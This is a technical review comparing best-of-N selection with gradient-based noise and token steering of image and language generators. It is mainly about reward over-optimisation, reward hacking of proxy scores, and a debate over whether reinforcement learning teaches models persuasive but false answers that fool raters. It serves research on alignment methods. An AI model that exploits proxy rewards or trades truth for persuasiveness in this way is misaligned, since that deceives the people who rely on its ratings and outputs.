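Hwang and Sung optimised the Aesthetic Score for 200 steps with FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX that they ran in one step. The other columns in the table show held-out rewards.

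| Safeguard | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5.99 | 0.219 | 0.296 | 0.83 |
| None | 7.01 | 0.213 | 0.268 | 0.41 |
| Tang and colleagues' penalty | 7.02 | 0.218 | 0.286 | 0.70 |
| Projected gradient only | 8.65 | 0.218 | 0.289 | 0.77 |
| Projected gradient and noise | 8.91 | 0.220 | 0.299 | 0.85 |

Without a safeguard, the Aesthetic Score rose by about one point while ImageReward fell by half. With both projections, the Aesthetic Score rose by nearly three points and the held-out rewards stayed at or slightly above their starting values. The proxy score alone therefore doesn't show how much quality an image has lost.

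Another of their tests shows directly that giving the noise the right length is not enough. They enlarged the block until it covered the whole spectrum, so the noise had exactly the right length and the right total magnitude but could concentrate on a few frequencies. The Aesthetic Score reached 7.88, but PickScore fell to 0.211 and HPSv2 to 0.262, both lower than with no safeguard.

Optimising the noise for one reward can raise some held-out rewards and lower others. When Hwang and Sung optimised PickScore on 1,000 prompts, it rose from 0.227 to 0.266 and HPSv2 rose from 0.286 to 0.315, but the Aesthetic Score fell from 5.71 to 5.62. They report no human ratings, and these reward models may share biases.

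The images also changed as a group, even though the noise met every condition. Hwang and Sung measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of image features in two sets of pictures. Two sets of unoptimised images were 14.5 apart, while the optimised images were 26.8 from the unoptimised ones made from the same starting noise. Measures of variety hardly changed. Hwang and Sung interpret the shift as genuine improvement, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the distance alone. But enforcing the second premise didn't keep the images typical of the generator.

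The projection also leaves the phases free, so it allows arrays that look nothing like noise. If every phase were zero, all the waves would peak at the same position, and one of the 16,384 numbers would be about 113 while the rest stayed small. This array meets every condition, although random sampling would never produce it. There is no evidence that an optimiser would find it.

### Typical noise and rare images

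Even with more tests, noise that passes them all could still produce atypical images. The proxy reward could again be a weighted sum of the numbers in the noise, this time with weights of 1/128 and −1/128 in an irregular pattern. Moving the noise a distance of 10 along this pattern raises the reward by 10 standard deviations, which random sampling would match about once in 10^23 draws. Yet each number changes by less than 0.08, and the noise's length grows only from 128 to about 128.4. The result still passes as ordinary noise in any test that doesn't use this particular pattern.

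The first premise is therefore weaker than the argument needs. Even if a random draw is very likely to give a realistic image, rare arrays that look ordinary may not, and an optimiser that stays among ordinary-looking arrays can still search for them. The images it finds may be good, but the premise doesn't guarantee that.

The argument is sound when applied to distributions. If we optimise many random starting arrays, the KL divergence between the optimised and original images is no larger than the divergence between the optimised and original noise, so keeping the second small keeps the first small. But neither the penalty nor the projection limits the divergence in the noise. In this example it is 50 nats, even though every array looks ordinary by itself.

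Over-optimisation can occur even when the images are typical of the generator. Best-of-N, for example, can over-optimise although it uses only randomly drawn noise. Tang and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In one, the reward has shortcuts and the images remain much like the generator's own. In the other, the images leave the generator's range. Their penalty addresses only the second kind.

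### MIRA's case for constraining images

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that constraints on noise are insufficient because nearby noise arrays can give very different images. They prove this for a simple generator that repeatedly multiplies a number by θ and adds fresh noise with variance σ². If θ is greater than 1, the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting values z₁ and z₂ approaches

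(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²)

after many steps. With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, this is 0.015 nats for θ = 2 and 50 nats for θ = 100. Since θ can be as large as we like, closeness in noise puts no limit on the divergence between outputs.

The calculation is correct, but it is about how close two noise vectors are, while the safeguards are meant to keep the noise typical of a random draw. Two independent draws of SDXL-Turbo's noise are about 181 apart, farther than either is from zero, and both are typical. Zhai and colleagues describe Direct Noise Optimization as limiting the size of the noise updates, but its penalty allows any distance from the start as long as the noise looks random. In their example, two typical starting values both give ordinary outputs, however much those outputs differ.

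MIRA's proof is thus meant to refute the first premise, the link from noise to images, but it instead refutes the claim that noise near its starting point gives an image near the original. The conclusion that constraints on noise are insufficient is still right, because a reward can favour rare images that ordinary-looking noise produces.

MIRA instead penalises change in the images. Ideally, the penalty would be the KL divergence between the image distributions from the optimised and original noise, but that is too hard to compute. MIRA therefore uses the diffusion model's score, which is the network's estimate of the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. It multiplies the squared size of the score by the variance of the noise at each generation step and adds up the results. To get the penalty, it subtracts the current noise's total from the original noise's total and multiplies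 the difference by a constant.

This is a loose substitute for the KL divergence. Two very different images can have equal totals, and the penalty is then zero. The difference can also be negative, unlike a KL divergence. Zhai and colleagues leave to future work how closely it follows the true divergence.

They tested MIRA on Stable Diffusion v1.5 by optimising the Aesthetic Score for 45 animal prompts. Without optimisation, the score averaged 5.37. In the table, Direct Noise Optimization includes Tang and colleagues' penalty. The last column shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o model chose the optimised image over an unoptimised one.

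| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score | Preferred to unoptimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 6.1 | 24.1 | 56% |
| Direct Noise Optimization | 9.0 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.6 | 26.0 | 60% |

Direct Noise Optimization had by far the highest proxy score and the lowest scores on both other measures. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", it produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. The 42% is 19 of 45 prompts, too small a sample to show that the images were worse than unoptimised ones. GPT-4o was also instructed to avoid oversaturated and oversharpened pictures, which put this method at a disadvantage because those are its usual faults.

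The human ratings are stronger evidence. In a study with 100 volunteers, MIRA's images won 80% of comparisons with those from Direct Noise Optimization. MIRA's lead was smaller with HPSv2 as the reward and newer generators, where it won 56% of comparisons against Direct Noise Optimization on SDXL and 63% against ReNO on SDXL-Turbo.

These comparisons don't show that a penalty on images works better than a penalty on noise, because the methods reached very different rewards. MIRA raised the Aesthetic Score by only 0.3 points, compared with 3.7 for Direct Noise Optimization. Stopping Direct Noise Optimization much earlier might have produced images as popular as MIRA's. In their tests with a darkness reward, Zhai and colleagues note that early stopping gives higher CLIP scores and lower rewards. They also don't report whether the noise remained typical in the failed runs, so the penalty may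 have been too weak to keep it typical.

### Searching without a gradient

In all these methods, the optimiser both follows a gradient and searches far beyond what random sampling could reach. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, ZeNO, that appears to separate the two, because it never differentiates the generator or the reward.

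1. Make 16 variations of the current noise, each with a little fresh noise mixed in.
2. Generate an image from each variation and score it.
3. Average the 16 arrays of fresh noise, weighting each by how far its image scored above or below the mean.
4. Move the current noise in the resulting direction, mix in a little random noise and rescale the array to its typical length.

Kim and colleagues repeat this 200 times, which takes 3,200 images. The method can use rewards that have no derivative, such as whether an object detector finds the right number of objects in a picture.

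However, when the variations are small, the weighted average in step 3 is an estimate of the gradient. The estimate is poor because 16 variations can't cover 16,384 dimensions. With a linear reward, its cosine similarity to the true gradient would be about 0.03. But over many rounds, the components along the gradient add up while the random ones largely cancel, so ZeNO still increases the reward. Its final noise is not one of 3,200 independent draws, so best-of-N's limit on the density ratio does not apply.

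Kim and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of generated images. On SDXL-Turbo, the average PickScore (on a scale 100 times that of Hwang and Sung) was 21.65 without optimisation, 23.08 with best-of-N and 23.43 with ZeNO. ORIGEN, which follows the true gradient with added randomness, reached only 21.50. On a test of whether objects were in the right positions, best-of-N scored 0.90 and ZeNO 0.68. Kim and colleagues attribute ZeNO's lower score to its dependence on its starting noise, which matters more when a small shift in position changes the reward greatly.

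The main image results report only the scores being optimised, with no held-out rewards or human ratings, so they can't show whether ZeNO damages images less than a gradient method does. ZeNO's only explicit constraint on the noise is rescaling it to the typical length, and the array of ones would satisfy that constraint. In a two-dimensional test with three clusters of outputs, ZeNO placed 70% of its samples in the cluster that should have received 67%. Gradient ascent placed only 38% there because it failed to find high rewards, not because it over-optimised.

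Other experiments suggest that the damage does not depend on differentiating the reward. Zhai and colleagues used Direct Noise Optimization to make images easier to compress as JPEG files. This reward has no derivative, so the method estimates its gradient from sampled scores, though it still differentiates the generator. The prompt asked for a blue pig, and within 50 steps the picture was nearly blank. Blank images score very high on this reward, so any method that searches far enough should end up with something similar.

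Following a true gradient does not always cause damage either. Hwang and Sung's runs with and without projection both used gradients for 200 steps, and the projected run lost almost no held-out quality while reaching a much higher score. The harm depends on whether the search reaches images that the proxy overrates, and both the search method and the noise constraint affect this. Isolating the effect of the gradient would require running ZeNO and gradient ascent to the same proxy reward under the same noise constraint, then asking people to rate the images.

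## Which method over-optimises more, and by what measure

People who consider best-of-N safer than gradient-based steering usually give three reasons: it doesn't search as far for high scores, it returns only outputs that the generator already produces, and its outputs have a higher true reward at an equal proxy score. Only the third would make best-of-N safer for someone who needs a particular proxy score. The first two could be true simply because best-of-N optimises less.

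### How far each method searches

Tang and colleagues found that, given a few minutes per image, noise optimisation can reach far higher scores than best-of-N. Best-of-N is therefore safe from any exploit that appears only at scores it would need too much compute to reach.

The difference between the methods can disappear when the budget is a few seconds. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-N, the gradient-based ReNO and the gradient-free ZeNO on SD-Turbo, a one-step image generator. They used the Aesthetic Score as the proxy and tested 45 animal prompts, with 16 final images for each.

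| Method | Aesthetic Score | Generator runs per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 6.09 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Best-of-32 | 6.57 | 32 | 2.51 |
| ReNO | 6.52 | 13 | 2.42 |
| ZeNO | 6.50 | 482 | 30.78 |

Best-of-32 and ReNO reached almost the same score in almost the same time. One run of ReNO takes about as long as 2.4 ordinary draws, so a gradient has to be quite informative to justify the extra time. Best-of-N did better on a language task, where the proxy was a classifier's probability that a text was about a given topic. Best-of-64 raised this probability from 0.14 to 0.96, while ZeNO took more than six times as long and reached only 0.54.

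The image test is close to the experiment needed to compare the methods' side effects, because all three search methods reached similar proxy scores with the same generator and prompts. Shin and colleagues also chose two measures that no method optimised: ImageReward, for how well an image fits its prompt, and LPIPS, for how much images of the same prompt differ. However, their comparison of the three methods lists only the Aesthetic Score and the compute used, so we can't tell which method damaged the images most. Any damage might also have been small, since the Aesthetic Score rose by only about half a point.

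They used the held-out measures mainly to compare retrained generators with their own method, Noise Policy Optimization. It leaves the image generator frozen and trains a second network to supply its starting noise. If g(z) is the image that the generator makes from noise z, the second network should produce z with a density proportional to

(normal density of z) × exp(λ r(g(z)))

When each noise array is weighted only by the reward of its image, the resulting images follow the reward-tilted distribution exactly. Retraining the generator for four-step sampling raised the proxy reward but greatly reduced ImageReward and image variety. Noise Policy Optimization preserved both better.

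Noise Policy Optimization can also search much further than best-of-N. On a protein-structure task whose proxy rewarded a varied mix of structural elements, the average score was −0.85 without optimisation, −0.29 with best-of-256 and 0.81 with Noise Policy Optimization. The second network learned from scores alone and the generator stayed frozen, so a long search doesn't require a reward gradient or any change to the generator's weights.

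### The debate over filtering and reinforcement learning

AI safety researchers have debated online the closely related question of whether filtering a generator's outputs is safer than retraining it with reinforcement learning. The argument for filtering has four steps.

1. Human raters make systematic mistakes. For example, they may prefer a well-argued invention to "I don't know".
2. In ordinary text, sounding well reasoned and being right tend to go together, and a generator trained on that text preserves some of the connection.
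3. Reinforcement learning raises ratings by whatever route works, so it can break the connection.
4. Filtering chooses among the generator's ordinary outputs, so the connection survives.

An example from the debate supports step 3. A generator mixes three components: a makes an output both true and persuasive, b makes it only true, and c makes it only persuasive. With equal weights, its truth is (a + b)/3 and its persuasiveness is (a + c)/3. Raters can measure only persuasiveness.

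Suppose the components vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, a and b average 1, and c averages 2. An ordinary output then has an average persuasiveness of 1 and an average truth of 0.67. Selecting the most persuasive of 1,000 outputs raises average persuasiveness to about 2.5. It also raises average truth to about 1.4, because a very persuasive output often has a high a. Reinforcement learning can instead change the weights of the mixture. It would put all the weight on c, which gives an average persuasiveness of 2 and an average truth of 0.

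Critics replied that the example depends on a limited generator. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for the reward-tilted distribution, in which high persuasiveness would still come partly from *a*. The generator in the example can't produce that distribution because it can change only its three weights. They also pointed out that strong enough filtering breaks connections too, if the highest-rated outputs are not the best ones. Filtering may look safer only because nobody filters hard enough to match the ratings that reinforcement learning achieves.

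In another exchange, one participant pointed out that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences with a cross-entropy of more than 30 nats under the original generator, whereas nobody will ever run best-of-exp(30), which takes about 10 trillion draws. The same person added that best-of-exp(30) isn't clearly safe either. A defender of filtering answered that 30 nats of reinforcement learning might still find a worse solution than 30 nats of selection, even if both solutions scored equally high. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between gold and proxy scores under both methods, which gives this answer little support.

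The example's failure doesn't carry over directly to a frozen generator, because its three weights can't change. Suppose instead that gradient ascent acts on the noise that determines a, b and c. It raises a and c equally, so truth reaches 1.4 when persuasiveness reaches 2.5, the same as under selection. Here too, both methods divide a proxy gain between truth and error according to the linear rule.

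If the gradient acts on the finished text, though, it can add persuasive wording without making the text more accurate. Inserting a few tokens in the middle of an answer may also change how the generator continues, much as changing the mixture would. The reply about the KL penalty doesn't apply to plain gradient steering, which has no such penalty.

The reply about best-of-exp(30) applies fully to frozen generators. Best-of-N's limit on the density ratio excludes almost nothing when N is that large.

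### True reward at the same proxy score

Best-of-N's density ratio depends only on the proxy score, so selection doesn't change the average true reward among outputs with the same score. We can therefore test the claim that best-of-N outputs have higher true reward than gradient-optimised outputs with the same proxy score by comparing the gradient-optimised outputs with ordinary outputs at that score.

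A few researchers did this at a workshop with small neural networks in place of real reward models.

1. They trained a network with three layers of ten neurons on 1,023 random data points and treated its output as the true reward.
2. They trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first, using only 50 points. Its output was the proxy reward.
3. They drew a million random points and computed both rewards for each.
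4. They moved the same million points through 50 gradient steps that raised the proxy, then computed both rewards again.
5. They sorted all the points into narrow bands of proxy reward and compared the average true reward of random and optimised points within each band.

The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results. Within the same band, the optimised points had a lower true reward than the random points fairly consistently. As a check, they selected the best of 100 random points by proxy reward, and the points selected this way matched the ordinary random points, as expected.

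They then trained the proxy to match the true reward's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values. This reversed the result. At the same proxy reward, the gradient-optimised points now had a clearly higher true reward than the random ones.

A short calculation suggests why. Let the proxy be U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error, and suppose that V and X depend on different features of the output. A small gradient step raises each of them in proportion to its squared slope. The true share of the proxy gain is therefore

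(mean squared slope of V) / (mean squared slope of V + mean squared slope of X)

The same formula holds for a slight reward tilt, used here as a stand-in for selection, except that variances replace squared slopes. The effect of selection therefore depends on the size of the error, while the effect of a gradient step depends on its slope.

For example, let V = √2 sin(x), which has a variance of 1 and a mean squared slope of 1 over a full cycle. The error depends on a second feature, y, and both features start at random points in their cycles.

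| Error | True share of gain, reward tilt | True share of gain, gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Small and rough: 0.1 sin(100y) | 99.5% | 2% |
| Large and smooth: 3 sin(y/10) | 18% | 96% |

These shares apply only to the first small amount of optimisation, but they show that either method can be far better than the other. Adversarial examples exploit rough errors. A smooth error could be a general bias that changes little between similar outputs.

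Reward models learn from comparisons between finished outputs, which doesn't directly constrain their slopes. In that respect they resemble the first version of the experiment, which favours best-of-N. But the experiment uses networks with a few dozen neurons and random targets, so it is weak evidence about large reward models. It also has no generator, so its results may not carry over to gradients that act on starting noise.

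### A gradient method that kept improving on text

An experiment with language models seems to show the opposite. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a method, GGRO, whose accuracy kept rising with more computation while that of best-of-N fell. GGRO intervenes where the generator is uncertain about the next token, as measured by entropy, which grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

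1. The generator extends the answer, always choosing its most probable token, until the entropy passes a threshold. The new text is the first version of a segment.
2. The program computes the derivative of the proxy reward with respect to the tokens in the segment.
3. It uses the derivative to choose a new opening token for the segment, called a nudging token.
4. The generator continues from the nudging token to the next point of high uncertainty, which gives another version of the segment.
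5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has S versions.
6. It keeps the version with the highest proxy reward and moves on to the next segment.

The published formula for step 3 has the wrong sign. Write g_j for the derivative of the reward with respect to token j. For every token other than the current one, the formula gives a weight of

exp(−g_j)

and the program picks the token with the largest weight. If one token has a derivative of 2 and another has −1, their weights are 0.14 and 2.7, so the formula picks the token that should lower the reward. Lin and Zhang want to raise it, which requires exp(g_j). The mistake probably comes from combining a sampling rule that increases a given function with a function defined as minus the reward.

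The error may be only in the paper. On 50 questions, GGRO's candidate segments had higher proxy rewards on average than segments sampled without a gradient. That would be surprising if the program were choosing tokens to lower the reward.

Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with best-of-N on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The generator was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the proxy was a Skywork reward model of the same size. They increased N from 2 to 48 for best-of-N and S from 1 to 8 for GGRO. Best-of-N over-optimised, since accuracy rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Under GGRO, accuracy rose throughout, while the proxy reward rose moderately and then levelled off.

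This doesn't show that gradient steering tolerates more optimisation, because GGRO reached lower proxy rewards than best-of-N. Best-of-N was also still improving at small N, when its proxy rewards were lower. Comparing the methods at equal optimisation pressure would require stopping best-of-N at GGRO's proxy reward, or pushing GGRO to the rewards at which best-of-N began to fail.

Lin and Zhang instead matched the methods by running time. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, GGRO took 367 minutes and best-of-64 took 1,293. On a helpfulness test with much shorter answers, GGRO took 252 minutes and best-of-64 took 201. If the time for best-of-N is proportional to N, GGRO took about as long as best-of-18 on the first test and best-of-80 on the second. The value of N that counts as equal compute therefore depends heavily on the task and the settings.

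GGRO also selects among candidates, so its results don't isolate the effect of the gradient. Lin and Zhang tested that effect by removing or changing one part of the method at a time. The table gives their results as percentages. The first results column is the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Version | Harmful requests answered | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
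|---|---|---|---|
| Full GGRO | 26.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 |
| Segments sampled without a gradient | 38.0 | 93.0 | 52.9 |
| Nudging token drawn at random, weighted by the gradient | 29.7 | 89.0 | 53.3 |
| Highest token probability in place of entropy | 32.0 | 91.0 | 52.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, removing the gradient lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, or about two of the 210 questions. Selecting segment by segment accounts for most of the improvement over the generator's ordinary accuracy of 44.1%. Lin and Zhang did not report how accuracy without the gradient changes as S grows, so segment selection may also explain why GGRO's accuracy kept rising.

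The gradient mattered more for harmful requests. In this test, the answer already began with "Sure, I can help with that", after which a generator seldom refuses. Best-of-64 still produced unsafe answers 34.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for GGRO in the main experiment. The gradient probably helped by supplying tokens that turned the answer towards a refusal. This improved coverage, since the method reached good answers that the generator rarely writes by itself, but it doesn't imply greater resistance to over-optimisation.

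Lin and Zhang suggest that GGRO resists over-optimisation because it compares fewer than ten candidates at a time, while best-of-N compares dozens. But comparing few candidates per segment doesn't guarantee weak optimisation overall, because the effects of the choices add up over an answer. Selecting the best of eight randomly sampled segments moves the distribution by up to 1.2 nats, so doing this for 16 segments in a row could move it by 19 nats. Best-of-48 on complete answers moves it by only 2.9 nats.

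### Incoherent text from changing every token

SEA, an earlier gradient method for text, intervenes much more widely. After the generator writes a complete answer, SEA repeatedly adjusts the numbers that determine the token probabilities, using the reward's gradient and some random noise. It then draws new tokens from the adjusted probabilities. These tokens may not fit together, so the generator rewrites the text.

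In Lin and Zhang's tests, the adjusted text was often incoherent, and the rewriting didn't fully repair it. The table compares SEA with best-of-64 for two sizes of Llama model, using helpfulness scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Generator and method | Helpfulness score | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, no optimisation | 8.03 | 44.1% |
| 8B, SEA | 7.34 | 49.9% |
| 8B, best-of-64 | 8.67 | 52.5% |
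| 3B, no optimisation | 7.66 | 39.5% |
| 3B, SEA | 6.89 | 30.7% |
| 3B, best-of-64 | 8.11 | 44.2% |

SEA lowered helpfulness with both generators, and with the smaller one it also lowered accuracy by almost nine points. This fits the concern that a gradient can take text outside the generator's normal range. However, Lin and Zhang don't report SEA's proxy rewards, so we can't tell whether SEA over-optimised the proxy reward or failed to raise it. They also developed a competing method, though they did tune SEA's settings.

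### Capping the reward

Capping the proxy reward might make strong steering safer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* using two methods, ARGS and Controlled Decoding, which steer a frozen language model token by token. Both favour tokens that should lead to a high reward, but neither uses the reward's gradient.

If every reward lies between 0 and B, reward tilting multiplies an output's weight by at least 1 and at most exp(λB). The density ratio therefore can't exceed exp(λB), and the KL divergence can't exceed λB nats. With λB = 3, no output becomes more than about 20 times as likely, about the same limit as for best-of-20. These limits apply to tilting complete answers. If a method applies an approximate tilt separately at each token, the limit can grow with the number of tokens.

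Wang and colleagues report that capping reduces reward hacking but also removes distinctions between good answers above the cap. They prove that, for a given maximum reward B, the best reward is B for answers above a threshold and 0 for answers below it. The threshold differs between prompts and equals the average true reward that the steered model achieves with this reward. The proof treats the original reward as the true reward, so it doesn't allow for errors in ranking.

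In practice, a smooth curve replaced the sudden step at the threshold. The next table shows Qwen3-8B's average rewards on Reddit questions, where the unsteered model averaged 2.95.

| Method | Original reward | Capped reward | Smoothed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.26 | 3.29 | 3.40 |
| Controlled Decoding | 3.10 | 2.96 | 3.37 |

Capping alone slightly raised ARGS's average reward and removed nearly all of Controlled Decoding's gain. But the same reward model both guided the steering and scored the answers, so these averages measure how well each version raised the proxy, not whether capping protected the true reward. Across all tests, GPT-4 rated answers from the smoothed threshold at least as good as those from the original reward in about 67% of comparisons. That figure counts ties as successes, so it could exceed 50% even if the two sets of answers were equally good.

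For gradient-based steering, a cap would also act as a stopping rule, because the reward is flat above the cap and its gradient there is zero. But choosing the cap would still require gold scores, and the cap would not prevent exploits that score below it. The two-level reward would be useless to a gradient method because it is flat on both sides of the threshold, although the smoothed version would still provide a gradient.

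### Choosing what to hold equal

Matching two methods by KL divergence compares them at the same distance from the generator. In the earlier example of a true reward with a peak, gradient ascent averages a true reward of 1.84, slightly below the 1.91 that best-of-1,000 averages at the same divergence. For real image generators, researchers can usually use the noise to calculate only an upper bound on the divergence.

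KL divergence can also mislead when a method is deterministic. As published, GGRO always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so its KL divergence from random sampling is the negative logarithm of the generator's probability of sampling that answer. If that probability is exp(-100), the divergence is 100 nats. Always choosing the most probable token could produce a similar figure without any reward model, so very little of GGRO's divergence might come from optimising the proxy.

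Matching the two methods by proxy score tests whether a high score means the same thing under both, so it is the most direct comparison for someone deciding whether to trust a score. The scores should match output by output, as in the experiment with small networks, because two methods with the same average score can have different spreads.

Comparing methods at equal compute is closer to the choice a user faces, but it favours methods that optimise badly. For example, guidance that can't move images between modes may look safe because it barely changes the proxy reward. The faster method can also look worse only because it has gone further past its peak. Zhai and colleagues' comparison of best-of-50 with Direct Noise Optimization has a similar problem, because the two methods reached very different proxy scores.

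An experiment could answer all three versions of the question by running both methods at many strengths and recording the proxy reward, true reward, compute and, where possible, KL divergence for each run. Each entry in the table below names the method with the lower true reward, and an empty cell means the case provides no such comparison.

| Case | Equal KL divergence | Equal proxy score | Equal compute |
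|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation: true reward with a peak, gradient acting on noise | Gradient, slightly | Gradient, slightly, at equal average scores | Gradient, if it runs far past the peak |
| Calculation: reward oversensitive to a faint texture, gradient acting on the finished output | Gradient, by far | Gradient, by far | |
| Small networks, proxy trained on values | | Gradient | |
| Small networks, proxy trained on slopes | | Best-of-N | |
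| Language model on MMLU-Pro | | | Best-of-N at large N, compared with GGRO, which also selects |
| Image generators, judged by held-out quality | | | |
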